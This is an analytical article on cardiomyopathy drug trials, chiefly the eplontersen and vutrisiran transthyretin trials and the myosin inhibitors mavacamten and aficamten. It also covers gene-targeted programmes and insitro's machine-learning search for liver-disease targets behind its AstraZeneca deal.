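|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stabiliser | 613 | 172 | 221 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.93) |
| Stabiliser | 819 | 209 | 171 | 1.14 (0.85 to 1.53) |

touchCARDIO, a cardiology news site, reported the 0.71 as a hazard ratio and called it nominally significant. "Nominally" means that the result would pass the usual 5% test if it were the only one in the trial. But the researchers had already used that test on the main endpoint, and the drug had failed it.

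A good result in one subgroup doesn't make up for a failed trial, because almost any large trial has a subgroup that looks good. The researchers divided patients into subgroups in seven ways, including by age, sex, region and stage of disease. If the drug did nothing and the seven divisions were unrelated, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant difference between subgroups. Such a difference is easy to explain biologically after the fact.

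The deaths in this trial show how misleading the practice can be. Among patients on a stabiliser, 44 died on eplontersen and 59 on placebo. Among those without one, 67 died on eplontersen and 71 on placebo. The deaths alone could suggest that eplontersen works better in patients who take a stabiliser, the opposite of what the main endpoint suggests.

The companies' term for the first group, "monotherapy", is also misleading. Of the 613 patients who started without a stabiliser, more than half began one later, typically after about 16 months. If eplontersen adds little to stabilisers, these patients would have diluted its measured effect, and the drug might work better in people who never take a stabiliser. The trial can't show that, because patients and their doctors chose when to start one.

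Still, this subgroup deserves more attention than most. The researchers planned the comparison in advance and balanced stabiliser use between the two groups when they assigned treatment. By a rough calculation, a gap as large as that between 0.71 and 1.14 would arise by chance in about one trial in 50. The result also makes biological sense. The strongest evidence for it comes from a separate trial of vutrisiran.

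AstraZeneca would probably need a new trial to win approval for patients who don't take a stabiliser. A placebo-controlled trial would be hard to run now that patients can choose from three approved drugs.

### Why vutrisiran succeeded

Alnylam tested vutrisiran in the HELIOS-B trial. *Gene Silencer Therapy in Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* (Gillmore, Hamatani and colleagues, 2026) compared that trial with CARDIO-TTRansform and pooled the results. It applied HELIOS-B's main endpoint to both trials, so the figures below include deaths from any cause and differ slightly from those above.

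| | HELIOS-B (vutrisiran) | CARDIO-TTRansform (eplontersen) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 654 | 1,432 |
| Enrolment | December 2019 to August 2021 | March 2020 to July 2023 |
| On a stabiliser at the start | 40% | 57% |
| Began one later | 13% | 24% |
| Fall in transthyretin | 81% | 72% |
| Rate ratio, all patients | 0.72 (0.56 to 0.93) | 0.86 (0.71 to 1.05) |
| Rate ratio, no stabiliser at the start | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.93) | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) |
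| Rate ratio, stabiliser at the start | 0.79 (0.51 to 1.21) | 1.06 (0.80 to 1.41) |

One trial succeeded and the other failed, but the difference between their overall results could be due to chance. Their results were nearly the same in patients who started without a stabiliser. Pooling the trials gave a rate ratio of 0.80 (0.69 to 0.94) for all patients, so silencing transthyretin helps people with this disease.

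The pooled figure was 0.69 for patients who started without a stabiliser and 0.97 for those who started with one. AstraZeneca uses the second figure to explain the trial's failure. Mina Makar, who runs the company's heart, kidney and metabolic business, said the trial had tested whether a second mechanism adds a benefit and that "unfortunately, there isn't" one, according to Fierce Pharma's *ESC*, a report from the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August.

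Alnylam disagrees. Its 2024 results suggested that adding vutrisiran to standard drugs helps patients, and this finding added billions of dollars to the company's market value (Gardner, 2026, *AstraZeneca, Ionis data spark debate about RNA drugs' impact*). Alnylam maintains in *New Data from ATTR and Hypertension Programs* (2026) that the benefit was consistent whether or not patients took tafamidis.

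"Consistent" overstates this evidence. Only 259 patients in HELIOS-B were taking tafamidis at the start, and the confidence interval for them includes both a halving of events and a 21% increase. On a 100-point quality-of-life scale, vutrisiran's advantage over placebo was 8.7 points without tafamidis and 1.8 points with it (AJMC, 2026).

Makar's answer is also too firm. In the pooled data, patients who took both a stabiliser and a silencer walked slightly further than those on a stabiliser and placebo, and fewer of them died (hazard ratio 0.67; 0.48 to 0.93). These are subgroup results and need the same caution as AstraZeneca's. The fairest reading is that a silencer adds much less for patients on a stabiliser than for those without one, and perhaps nothing.

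Stabilisers also explain only part of the gap between the two trials. If the pooled figures of 0.69 and 0.97 are right, the share of patients taking stabilisers at the start would produce a rate ratio of about 0.80 in HELIOS-B and 0.85 in CARDIO-TTRansform. The actual ratios were 0.72 and 0.86, so stabiliser use accounts for perhaps a third of the difference.

Vutrisiran's stronger effect on the protein may explain some of the rest. It left 19% of transthyretin in the blood, while eplontersen left 28%. But the trials used different laboratory tests, and more patients in the eplontersen trial took stabilisers, which raise transthyretin levels and would make eplontersen look weaker.

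CARDIO-TTRansform also admitted sicker patients than HELIOS-B, which excluded people with very high levels of NT-proBNP, the blood marker of heart strain. The eplontersen trial set no upper limit. In the pooled data, silencers cut events by 35% in patients with lower NT-proBNP but by only 7% in those with higher levels. The statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than for the difference by stabiliser use. It is also biologically plausible, because a drug that slows new amyloid can do little for a heart that already contains a lot of it. AstraZeneca may therefore have treated many patients too late, as it may have done with AZD2693.

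### What a known target could not do

Eplontersen's failure doesn't support AstraZeneca's statement that researchers have struggled to find the root drivers of the diseases it chose for the insitro deal. The driver of ATTR-CM is known, and eplontersen reduced it by more than two-thirds, but the drug added no measurable benefit to current treatment on the trial's main endpoint.

The treatment that patients already received had changed since the tafamidis trial. In that trial, 43% of placebo patients died within 30 months, compared with 18% within about 32 months in CARDIO-TTRansform. Doctors now diagnose the disease earlier, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, but there were clearly fewer deaths for eplontersen to prevent. When CARDIO-TTRansform began in 2020, tafamidis had been on the US market for less than a year.

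A company that picks a heart target in 2027 faces the same problem over a longer period, as it would in MASH. Human genetics can show that a protein causes a disease, as it did for transthyretin, but it can't show whether a second drug against the same process will add any benefit. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Fierce Pharma, expect the result to make it harder for next-generation silencers to prove their value. Several companies are testing these drugs, which lower transthyretin further and for longer. If one of them helps patients who already take stabilisers, eplontersen's failure will look more like the result of a weak drug than of a crowded target.

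Patients still need better treatments. About one in six patients in CARDIO-TTRansform died before week 140, even though most took a stabiliser. Drugs that work in other ways, such as by removing existing amyloid or changing how heart muscle responds to it, would compete less directly with tafamidis. AstraZeneca has not said whether insitro will look for targets for such drugs.

The failure may even have made AstraZeneca less interested in amyloid. In the August interview, Makar said the company was focusing on the links between heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and gave high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, diabetes and obesity as examples. Heart muscle disease was not among them, though the insitro deal came seven weeks later.

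### Anselamimab and AstraZeneca's other amyloid drugs

Eplontersen is still sold as Wainua for nerve damage caused by inherited transthyretin amyloidosis. Regulators in more than 20 countries have approved it for that use, and the heart trial does not affect those approvals.

AstraZeneca had already failed with anselamimab, an antibody from its rare disease division Alexion meant to clear amyloid from the heart. The drug targets light-chain amyloidosis, in which faulty plasma cells in the bone marrow release misshapen pieces of antibody. These pieces form fibres in the heart and kidneys, much as transthyretin does, but the disease often kills faster than transthyretin amyloidosis. Chemotherapy can suppress the faulty cells but leaves the existing fibres in place. Anselamimab binds to the fibres and prompts the body to destroy them.

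Alexion tested anselamimab in two parallel phase 3 trials, together called CARES, in 406 newly diagnosed patients with advanced heart damage. Two-thirds received the drug and one-third a placebo, in addition to chemotherapy. The main endpoint compared patients first on how long they lived and then on how often they were hospitalized for heart problems. AstraZeneca's *Update on CARES Phase III clinical programme of anselamimab* (July 2025) announced that the drug had missed this endpoint.

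The company again reported a benefit in a subgroup it had specified in advance, this time a "highly clinically meaningful" improvement in survival and hospital stays. It did not say who these patients were or give any figures, which makes the claim much weaker than the one for eplontersen. Better background treatment may have contributed to this failure too, because about 80% of patients also received daratumumab, an antibody that kills plasma cells. Prothena's birtamimab, another antibody against light-chain amyloid, had failed in phase 3 two months earlier.

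AstraZeneca's main remaining hope in amyloid heart disease is cliramitug (ALXN2220), an antibody that attaches to misfolded transthyretin in the heart so that immune cells can remove it. In a phase 1 trial of 40 patients, published in 2023, heart scans suggested that higher doses reduced amyloid over a year. The scans measure amyloid only indirectly, and the trial was too small to show whether patients lived longer. In February 2026, AstraZeneca's *Full year Q4 2025 clinical trial appendix* listed cliramitug's phase 3 trial, DepleTTR-CM, among the major results the company expected in 2026 or 2027.

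The company also planned to combine its two transthyretin drugs. AstraZeneca's *A Phase IIb, Randomised, Double-blind, Placebo-controlled, Multicentre Study* describes a trial in which all 326 patients would take eplontersen and some would also take the antibody ALXN2220. The company last updated the trial's entry in June 2026, a month before it announced eplontersen's failure, and does not appear to have said whether the trial will go ahead. The combination now looks less attractive because eplontersen has no approval for ATTR-CM and most patients already take a stabiliser.

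DepleTTR-CM will test a different idea from CARDIO-TTRansform, because clearing existing amyloid does not duplicate the effect of tafamidis. If the antibody works, AstraZeneca will have found a useful new way to treat the disease without identifying a new protein that causes it. All three of the company's amyloid heart drugs will have failed in phase 3 if it does not.

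## Mavacamten and the cardiomyopathies without a targeted drug

Mavacamten, a daily capsule from Bristol Myers Squibb, was the first drug to act on the underlying fault in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The FDA approved it in April 2022, 32 years after researchers identified the first gene that causes the disease. Dilated cardiomyopathy still has no such drug. Researchers have linked it to dozens of genes, but doctors treat nearly all patients with general heart failure drugs.

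### How mavacamten calms heart muscle

Heart muscle contracts when a protein called myosin pulls on another called actin. Each myosin molecule has two heads that use energy to grab an actin filament, pull it and let go. Between beats, many of the heads fold back and rest.

In 1990 a Harvard team traced hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in a large family to MYH7, the gene for the heart's main myosin. Most of the cases that genetic tests can explain come from variants in MYH7 or in MYBPC3, the gene for a protein that helps hold myosin's heads at rest. Many of these variants leave fewer heads resting. Suppose 40% of the heads are normally free to pull and a variant raises that to 50%. Each beat then starts with a quarter more heads available. The muscle squeezes too hard, relaxes poorly and uses extra energy, and over the years the heart wall thickens.

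Mavacamten binds to myosin and keeps more of its heads at rest. In 2016, scientists from MyoKardia, which developed the drug, and their academic partners reported in *Science* that it prevented heart muscle thickening in young mice with human MYH7 variants. The dose has to be right, because the heart can't pump enough blood if too many myosin heads are at rest.

### EXPLORER-HCM

MyoKardia first tested the drug in the obstructive form of the disease, in which thick muscle partly blocks blood leaving the heart. Doctors measure the blockage as a gradient, the drop in pressure between the pumping chamber and the artery it empties into. In a 12-week phase 2 trial without a placebo group, the gradient after exercise fell by up to 89 mmHg, according to the review *Treatment options for hypertrophic obstructive cardiomyopathy in the era of myosin inhibitors*.

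The phase 3 trial, EXPLORER-HCM, enrolled 251 patients who had symptoms and a gradient of at least 50 mmHg despite standard drugs. They took mavacamten or a placebo for 30 weeks. According to the review *Cardiac myosin inhibitors in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, doctors started patients on 5 mg a day and adjusted the dose at weeks 8 and 14, based on the gradient and the drug's level in the blood.

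The main endpoint combined exercise capacity with symptoms. Researchers measured peak oxygen use, the most oxygen a person's body can take up during hard exercise. They graded symptoms on the New York Heart Association scale, which runs from class I (none in ordinary activity) to class IV (symptoms at rest). A patient met the endpoint if peak oxygen use rose by at least 1.5 mL per kilogram per minute and symptoms improved by one class, or if peak oxygen use rose by at least 3.0 mL per kilogram per minute and symptoms didn't move to a worse class.

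| Result at 30 weeks | Mavacamten (123 patients) | Placebo (128 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint | 37% | 17% |
| Symptoms better by at least one class | 65% | 31% |
| Change in gradient after exercise | −47 mmHg | −10 mmHg |
| Class I and gradient below 30 mmHg | 27.4% | 0.8% |

The last row comes from the review *Mavacamten in the Treatment of Obstructive Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*. *Comprehensive Review*, an overview of mavacamten and its main rival, reports a difference of 19.4 percentage points on the main endpoint (confidence interval 8.7 to 30.1). Doctors would therefore need to treat about five people for one more to meet that endpoint. The trial was too short to show whether the drug prevents sudden death or helps patients live longer.

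Mavacamten's main danger follows from how it works: it can leave the heart pumping too weakly. Doctors measure this with the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat. It is usually at least 55% in a healthy heart, but it fell below 50% in 5.7% of patients. The falls were reversible, but the drug's US label carries a prominent warning about heart failure, and patients need regular heart scans.

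Mavacamten also spared some patients a procedure to remove or destroy part of the heart wall. The review *Differentiating Cardiac Troponin Levels During Cardiac Myosin Inhibition* describes VALOR-HCM, a trial in 112 people whose symptoms were bad enough to justify the procedure. After 16 weeks, about 18% of those on mavacamten still qualified for it or had chosen to have it, compared with 77% on placebo.

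Only about a quarter of the EXPLORER-HCM patients with genetic test results had a variant known to cause the disease. If mavacamten had helped only those patients, roughly three in four of them would have had to respond because of the drug, which is hard to believe. A target found through rare families seems to have helped a much wider group. This is a strong reason to look for genetic causes of heart muscle disease, even when each gene explains few cases. The search can also be lucrative. Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to buy MyoKardia, mavacamten's developer, for $13.1 billion in October 2020, before the drug was on the market.

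### Aficamten and the non-obstructive form

Cytokinetics sells a second myosin inhibitor, aficamten, as Myqorzo. The drug leaves the body faster than mavacamten, so doctors can adjust the dose sooner. The FDA approved it in December 2025 for adults with symptoms from obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

In November 2026 the FDA added the results of another trial, MAPLE-HCM, to aficamten's label. The trial assigned 175 adults to aficamten or metoprolol, a beta blocker that doctors have long used as a first treatment (Steinzor, 2026, *FDA Adds Head-to-Head MAPLE-HCM Data to Aficamten Label in oHCM*). After 24 weeks, the change in peak oxygen use was 2.3 mL per kilogram per minute better on aficamten than on metoprolol (Livingston, 2026, *FDA Updates Aficamten Label With MAPLE-HCM Data in Obstructive HCM*). About half of that difference came from patients on metoprolol getting worse, as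 one might expect with a drug that slows the heart during exercise. The result is still useful because many patients take a beta blocker for years.

Roughly a third of people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy have no significant obstruction, even during exercise. Their main problem is a stiff heart that fills poorly. Both companies hoped that making the muscle contract less forcefully would help it relax, but the benefit has been much smaller than in the obstructive form.

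MAVERICK-HCM, the phase 2 trial of mavacamten in these patients, included 59 people and lasted 16 weeks. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, fell by about half on the drug and hardly changed on placebo, but exercise capacity and symptoms did not clearly improve. Bristol Myers Squibb then ran a phase 3 trial, ODYSSEY-HCM, which failed in 2025. Desai and colleagues published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

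Cytokinetics then succeeded with aficamten in ACACIA-HCM, which enrolled 517 adults at 182 hospitals, according to Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *Aficamten Tested in 517 Adults With Nonobstructive HCM* (2026). The other ACACIA-HCM figures below come from secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, *Cytokinetics' aficamten meets both primary endpoints in Phase 3 ACACIA-HCM nHCM trial* (2026). The main endpoints in both trials were peak oxygen use and a 100-point score for symptoms and daily function.

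| | ODYSSEY-HCM (mavacamten) | ACACIA-HCM (aficamten) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 580 | 517 |
| Length of treatment | 48 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Advantage over placebo on the symptom score | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Advantage in peak oxygen use (mL/kg/min) | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Met its main endpoints | No | Yes |
| Ejection fraction below 50%, drug and placebo | 21.5% and 1.7% | 10.5% and 0.8% |

Although one trial failed and the other succeeded, the two drugs' benefits were fairly close, and the differences between the trials could easily be due to chance. A rough pooling gives an advantage of about 2.9 points and 0.6 mL, compared with 9.1 points and 1.4 mL in EXPLORER-HCM. Doctors usually take 5 points as the smallest change that matters to a patient, so the average benefit in the non-obstructive form is modest, though some patients will gain more. Aficamten may be safer than mavacamten, since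 fewer patients had a low ejection fraction, but nobody has compared them directly. Serious adverse events were more common on aficamten (20.2%) than on placebo (14.7%).

Researchers have since looked for benefits that these averages might miss. *Aficamten benefits in nonobstructive HCM may extend beyond symptom relief, peak VO2* (Buzby, 2026) describes an analysis that combined symptoms and exercise capacity with measures of how well the heart fills. About 53% of patients on aficamten and 13% on placebo improved on at least three of the five measures. The gap is large partly because the drug readily changes measures that patients can't feel. Maron (2026), who presented the analysis, argues in *ACACIA-HCM Analysis Underscores Aficamten’s Effect on nHCM Outcome Measures* that better filling led to the clinical improvement.

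Heart scans support part of that argument. Steinzor (2026) reports in *Aficamten Reduces LV Mass, Wall Thickness in Nonobstructive HCM* that the heart's main chamber lost mass and its walls became thinner over 36 weeks. Most of the change was in the muscle cells, and scarring did not change significantly. Scars may be one reason the benefit is small, because they keep a heart stiff even when its muscle relaxes well.

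In November 2026 Cytokinetics was preparing to ask the FDA to extend aficamten's approval to non-obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which still has no approved drug. A large group of patients therefore needs better treatment, even though hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is the cardiomyopathy with the best-known causes. A drug aimed at a new target would probably have to reduce stiffness or scarring more than change the strength of contraction.

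### Dilated cardiomyopathy and its genes

Dilated cardiomyopathy is common for a disease without a targeted drug. An old study in Minnesota found it in about one in 2,700 people, while a widely cited 2013 estimate puts it at at least one in 250. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, about half of patients died within five years of diagnosis. Survival is now far better, and some specialist clinics report that more than 80% of patients live at least five years. Some patients still need a transplant or die suddenly from an abnormal heart rhythm.

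Genetic tests find a likely cause in perhaps a third of patients. The genes have very different jobs, so one drug is unlikely to correct them all:

| Gene | What its protein does | Rough share of patients | Targeted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTN | Acts as a spring inside the muscle | 15% to 25% | None in late-stage trials |
| LMNA | Supports the cell nucleus | About 5% | A phase 3 drug failed in 2022 |
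| PLN | Restrains the pump that clears calcium between beats | Rare in most countries, up to 15% in the Netherlands | AstraZeneca's AZD4063, phase 1 |
| BAG3 | Helps to clear damaged proteins | 2% to 3% | Gene therapies in early trials |

TTN is the most commonly mutated of these genes, and its variants are among the hardest to interpret. Variants that cut its protein short can cause the disease, but roughly one in 200 people has one, and most of them have healthy hearts. Heavy drinking, pregnancy and some cancer drugs can bring on the disease in carriers. Other genes probably affect carriers' risk too, and a gene that protected them might be a good drug target.

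### What general heart failure drugs do

A weak heart prompts the body to release adrenaline and other hormones that narrow blood vessels and make the kidneys retain salt. This keeps blood pressure up for a while, but it makes the heart work harder and damages it further. Standard drugs interrupt this cycle. Beta blockers blunt the effect of adrenaline, and some drugs block the other hormones. Pills such as AstraZeneca's dapagliflozin also reduce deaths and hospital stays.

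These drugs work well for many patients, whatever started the disease, but they leave the original fault in place, so a heart can recover without being cured. TRED-HF, a British trial published in *The Lancet* in 2019, recruited 51 people whose hearts had recovered on treatment. Of the 25 who first tapered off their drugs, 11 relapsed within six months, compared with none of those who continued.

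In dilated cardiomyopathy, the heart contracts too weakly. Omecamtiv mecarbil, a drug from Cytokinetics, strengthens contraction, the opposite of what mavacamten does. Cytokinetics tested it in more than 8,000 people with heart failure, many of whom had a weak heart for reasons other than dilated cardiomyopathy. It cut the combined rate of heart failure events and cardiovascular deaths by 8% but did not reduce deaths alone, and the FDA rejected it in 2023. The drug also doesn't correct underlying causes such as a faulty nuclear protein or a shortage of BAG3.

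### REALM-DCM

Variants in the LMNA gene cause one of the most dangerous forms of dilated cardiomyopathy, with a high risk of sudden death, often before age 60. In mice with faulty LMNA, the stress enzyme p38 is unusually active in the heart, and blocking it improves heart function. Pfizer acquired a p38 blocker, later called PF-07265803, when it bought Array BioPharma in 2019.

The early human evidence came from 12 patients, who walked an average of 69 metres further in six minutes after 12 weeks on the drug. The study had no placebo group, and people often walk further when they repeat the test. Pfizer stopped the placebo-controlled phase 3 trial, REALM-DCM, in 2022 after an interim analysis suggested it was very unlikely to succeed.

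In a trial that Garcia-Pavia and colleagues reported in *Circulation: Heart Failure* in 2024, 77 patients received the drug or a placebo. At 24 weeks, the difference in walking distance was about 5 metres (confidence interval −24 to 34). NT-proBNP fell more on the drug, so it may have eased strain on the heart without helping patients walk further.

A company that knows which gene causes a disease still has to find the right place to intervene. The doctors in REALM-DCM knew which gene had caused each patient's disease, but they lacked a good way to correct it because the drug acted on p38, which is several steps away from the faulty protein. Gilead's selonsertib, which reduced p38 activity in the liver, also failed.

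### Gene therapy and RNA silencing

Gene therapy acts closer to the genetic fault because doctors infuse a harmless virus that carries a working copy of the gene into the patient's cells. This suits BAG3, since many of its harmful variants leave patients with too little of a normal protein, and the gene fits in the usual viruses. TTN is more than 20 times too long to fit. LMNA is small enough, but many of its variants produce a harmful protein that an extra healthy copy of the gene would not remove.

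At least three companies have gene therapies for BAG3 disease. Rocket Pharmaceuticals is testing RP-A701 as a single infusion in high-risk adults, according to Mayo Clinic's *A Phase 1 AAV Gene Therapy Trial Evaluating Safety And Preliminary Efficacy*. Xogene's *An AAV Gene Therapy Trial of AFTX-201 in Adults* lists a similar trial from Affinia Therapeutics in people aged 18 to 55. AstraZeneca has a third therapy through Alexion. These early trials have no placebo groups and mainly test safety.

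Safety is a serious concern because gene therapy needs a large dose of virus to reach the heart. In 2025 a patient died after receiving Rocket's gene therapy for Danon disease, another inherited heart muscle disease, and the FDA paused that trial for about three months.

### AstraZeneca's own programmes

Outside amyloid disease, AstraZeneca's cardiomyopathy drugs have all been for the dilated form. Its February 2026 pipeline list included no drugs for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. In that update, AstraZeneca removed one drug for dilated cardiomyopathy, AZD0233, and added another, AZD4063.

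AZD0233 blocked CX3CR1, a receptor through which a chemical signal called fractalkine attracts white blood cells. Both are more abundant in the hearts of people with heart failure, according to BioWorld's *Characterization of Astrazeneca’s AZD-0233 for cardiovascular disease* (2025), so blocking the receptor might reduce harmful inflammation. Cenicriviroc was a similar attempt to treat MASH. AstraZeneca stopped AZD0233's phase 1 trial in January 2026 because a long-term laboratory safety study found a harmful effect, according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca relaxed about relaxin drug's poor efficacy*. The trial was in healthy volunteers, so it could not show whether the drug helps people with heart disease.

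AZD4063 is for people with the PLN variant R14del. The altered protein clumps inside heart muscle cells. In a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, an antisense oligonucleotide that lowered PLN prevented the clumps in mice with the variant, and the mice lived about three times as long. AZD4063 appears to use the same strategy, since its trial measures PLN messenger RNA, according to ctis.eu's *A trial to learn how safe AZD4063 is*. That European listing gives a start date of November 2025 and a planned enrolment of 36. AstraZeneca's *A Phase I first-in-human study to investigate safety, tolerability, and pharmacokinetics*, updated in August 2026, lists 23 participants, who receive the drug as an injection under the skin. The company does not appear to have published results.

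AstraZeneca's gene therapy for BAG3 disease, ALXN2350, is in a phase 1/2 trial. The gene therapy database SCGE lists three dose levels, only six planned participants and a completion date of January 2032.

AstraZeneca has also worked on drugs for heart failure more broadly that imitate relaxin, a hormone that widens blood vessels. It dropped the injected version, AZD3427, after weak results in 260 people, and continued with a pill, AZD5462. Neither drug corrects a cause of cardiomyopathy.

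AZD4063 and ALXN2350 show that AstraZeneca was already willing to develop drugs for single genes. Each drug can help only a small share of patients. A drug whose target mattered across many genetic causes, as myosin does in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, would be worth much more, but AstraZeneca has none in its dilated cardiomyopathy pipeline.

### Why the field might suit a search for targets

AstraZeneca has not given detailed scientific reasons for choosing heart muscle disease, so those below are inferences.

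The first is that many patients have no known causal gene, but their disease still seems to be partly inherited. In a 2024 study in *Nature Genetics*, Zheng and colleagues compared the DNA of more than 14,000 people who had dilated cardiomyopathy to that of people who didn't, and added heart scan data from about 36,000 volunteers. They found 80 places in the genome linked to the disease. Each has a small effect, but a gene behind one of them could still be a good target, because a drug can change a protein far more than a common variant does.

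Heart scans make this kind of research easier than it is in MASH. Magnetic resonance imaging directly shows the size of the heart's chambers, the thickness of its walls and how well it pumps. By 2025 the UK Biobank, a health research database, held scans of 100,000 volunteers. Software can measure all of those hearts for genome-wide association studies, which can help explain disease. In 2021 Tadros and colleagues reported, also in *Nature Genetics*, that many common genetic variants that raise the risk of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy lower the risk of the dilated form. A machine learning company could look for patterns in the scans that standard measurements miss.

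However, most of these volunteers have healthy hearts, so the scans may identify genes that no longer matter once a heart has failed, as may have happened with AZD2693 in the liver. AstraZeneca's rivals can also use the UK Biobank and the 80 published locations, so any advantage for AstraZeneca would have to come from working out which genes at those locations matter, or from data its rivals lack.

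Heart tissue is scarce, which makes this research difficult and gives insitro's lab-grown cells a clear use. A heart biopsy carries a small risk of puncturing the heart wall, so many research samples come from transplant patients, whose disease is at its last stage. Scientists can instead turn a patient's blood or skin cells into beating heart muscle cells, alter one gene at a time and see how contraction changes. But these cells resemble fetal heart cells more than adult ones, and they don't have to pump blood against pressure, so a target that looks good in a dish could still fail in an adult heart.

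## CTRO-1013 and insitro's record in liver disease

CTRO-1013, insitro's own drug candidate for MASH, is an siRNA that lowers the liver's production of insulin receptor substrate 1 (IRS1), a protein that helps liver cells respond to insulin. insitro found the target by applying machine learning to health data from about 263,000 people, then tested the gene in cells and animals. In mice, silencing IRS1 reduced liver fat and lowered two blood markers linked to liver damage and scarring.

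insitro has worked on fatty liver disease since 2019, but it had not tested any of its drugs in people when AstraZeneca signed the deal in October 2026. CTRO-1013 is still the best public example of how the company gets from a database to a drug.

### The Gilead partnership

Gilead hired insitro in April 2019 to look for targets in MASH. According to BioSpace's *Gilead Forges NASH Deal With insitro*, Gilead's drug selonsertib had already failed in a phase 3 trial by then. AstraZeneca was in a similar position seven years later, after AZD2693 and eplontersen.

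Gilead agreed to pay insitro $15 million upfront, up to $35 million more in the near term, and up to $200 million for each of five targets (Gilead, 2019), for a maximum of $1.05 billion before royalties. BioPharma Dive reported that the partnership was to last three years. The companies wanted to learn how the disease gets worse or better in different patients and to predict who would respond to a drug. Gilead would make and develop the drugs, and insitro could choose to share development and sales in the United States.

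Neither company appears to have announced a drug from this work. Companies rarely publicise early laboratory projects, so Gilead may have dropped the targets or may still be studying some of them. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence against insitro's methods. However, the deals do show that a headline value can far exceed what a company receives. The Gilead and Bristol Myers Squibb deals alone could have paid more than $3 billion. In June 2026, insitro (2026) put its total revenue from Gilead, Bristol Myers Squibb and Eli Lilly at about $140 million.

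| Partner | Start | Disease area | Who runs human trials | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilead | 2019 | MASH | Gilead | No drug announced |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | 2020 | ALS | Bristol Myers Squibb | First target chosen in 2024, two more in 2026 |
| Eli Lilly | 2024 | Metabolic disease, including MASLD | insitro | No human trials yet |
| AstraZeneca | 2026 | MASH and cardiomyopathies | AstraZeneca | None yet |

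### The Lilly agreements

In the Lilly agreements of October 2024, insitro was the company developing the drugs. It already had two siRNAs, each against a different liver target, and Lilly gave it an option to license a version of GalNAc to get them into liver cells. In a third agreement, the two companies would develop an antibody against another metabolic target until they had a candidate ready for further development, and insitro would then continue alone. insitro kept worldwide rights to all three programmes, while Lilly could receive milestone payments and royalties.

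BioPharma Dive cautioned at the time that drugs discovered with AI had yet to be proven in clinical trials. According to an industry report quoted by 金融界, about 175 such projects have entered human trials since 2019, and none had led to an approved drug by October 2026.

The companies added another agreement in September 2025. Goodwin (2025), a law firm that advised insitro, says they are using Lilly's data to build models that predict how small molecules behave in the body. These models might help with heart targets, because GalNAc does not carry drugs into heart muscle and a pill might be more practical.

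### How insitro estimated liver fat

insitro's first problem was that few people with fatty livers know they have them. The UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers, but only about 2% of those in insitro's analysis had a recorded diagnosis. MRI scans suggested that 24% had a fatty liver. A genetic study that relied on diagnoses would have counted most of them as healthy.

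MRI measures liver fat well, but only about 33,000 volunteers had usable measurements. In *Machine learning across multiple imaging and biomarker modalities in the UK Biobank*, Somineni, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) describe how insitro used the scans to train models that estimate liver fat from cheaper data. One model used DXA scans, the low-dose X-rays that doctors use to check bone density. Another used fats and other small molecules in the blood. A third combined routine blood tests with body measurements such as weight. The researchers held back some of the people with MRI scans to check the estimates, then ran a separate genome-wide association study on each set:

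| Source of the liver fat figure | People in the genetic study | Variation in MRI liver fat explained | Genetic signals | Rough equivalent in MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 23,658 | 100% (the reference) | 7 | 24,000 |
| DXA scans | 46,461 | 63% to 65% | 15 | 30,000 |
| Small molecules in blood | 82,138 | 34% | 55 | 28,000 |
| Routine tests and body measurements | 262,927 | 37% | 314 | 97,000 |

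The last column is a rough calculation. Errors in the estimates weaken their link to genes, so 100 people whose estimates explain 37% of the variation give about as much information as 37 people with MRI scans. On that basis, the routine tests gave the most information about liver fat despite being fairly inaccurate, because so many people had taken them.

The same calculation suggests that the DXA scans and the blood molecules should have been about equally good at finding genes for liver fat, yet the blood molecules produced nearly four times as many signals. Some of the extra signals may therefore come from genes that affect blood fats, whether or not they affect the liver. PNPLA3, the best-established gene for fatty liver, also showed a weaker link to the blood-based estimates than to DXA, and its effect went in the wrong direction in the study of blood molecules.

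Somineni and colleagues checked this in several ways. When they left out one blood test, or one group of related tests, the genetic results stayed similar. Across the genome, the estimates from routine tests had a correlation of 0.88 with diagnosed fatty liver disease, where 1 would mean that the same variants affect both in the same way. They could compare 196 new signals from the routine tests with a study of diagnosed patients, and 153 (78%) had an effect in the same direction. About half would match by chance even if none were relevant to the diagnosed disease, so perhaps a little over half of the new signals are relevant to it.

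The study also linked liver fat to the gene for FGF21, the hormone that efruxifermin and competing drugs mimic. The researchers knew of no earlier human genetic support for that target. Because drugs of this type have improved scarring in phase 2 trials, the result suggests the method can find useful targets.

All the volunteers in the genetic studies were of white British ancestry. The method may therefore miss variants that are common only in other populations, including some populations with higher rates of fatty liver disease.

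### From 480 signals to one gene

insitro later extended the analysis and now counts 480 signals. The company calls IRS1 the strongest of them. MRI studies usually find the strongest link at PNPLA3, so this ranking needs some explanation. insitro may have been judging the genetic, cell and animal evidence together. Or its estimates of liver fat may partly measure insulin resistance, which changes many of the same blood tests and has a well-known connection to IRS1.

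The company then tested IRS1 in a line of liver cancer cells and in liver cells taken from people. insitro's *Revealing MASLD's Genetic Architecture* (2025) describes how its scientists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch the gene off in some cells and increase its activity in others, then gave the cells different amounts of fatty acids, glucose and insulin. Cells without IRS1 had few, small fat droplets, while cells with extra IRS1 filled with large ones.

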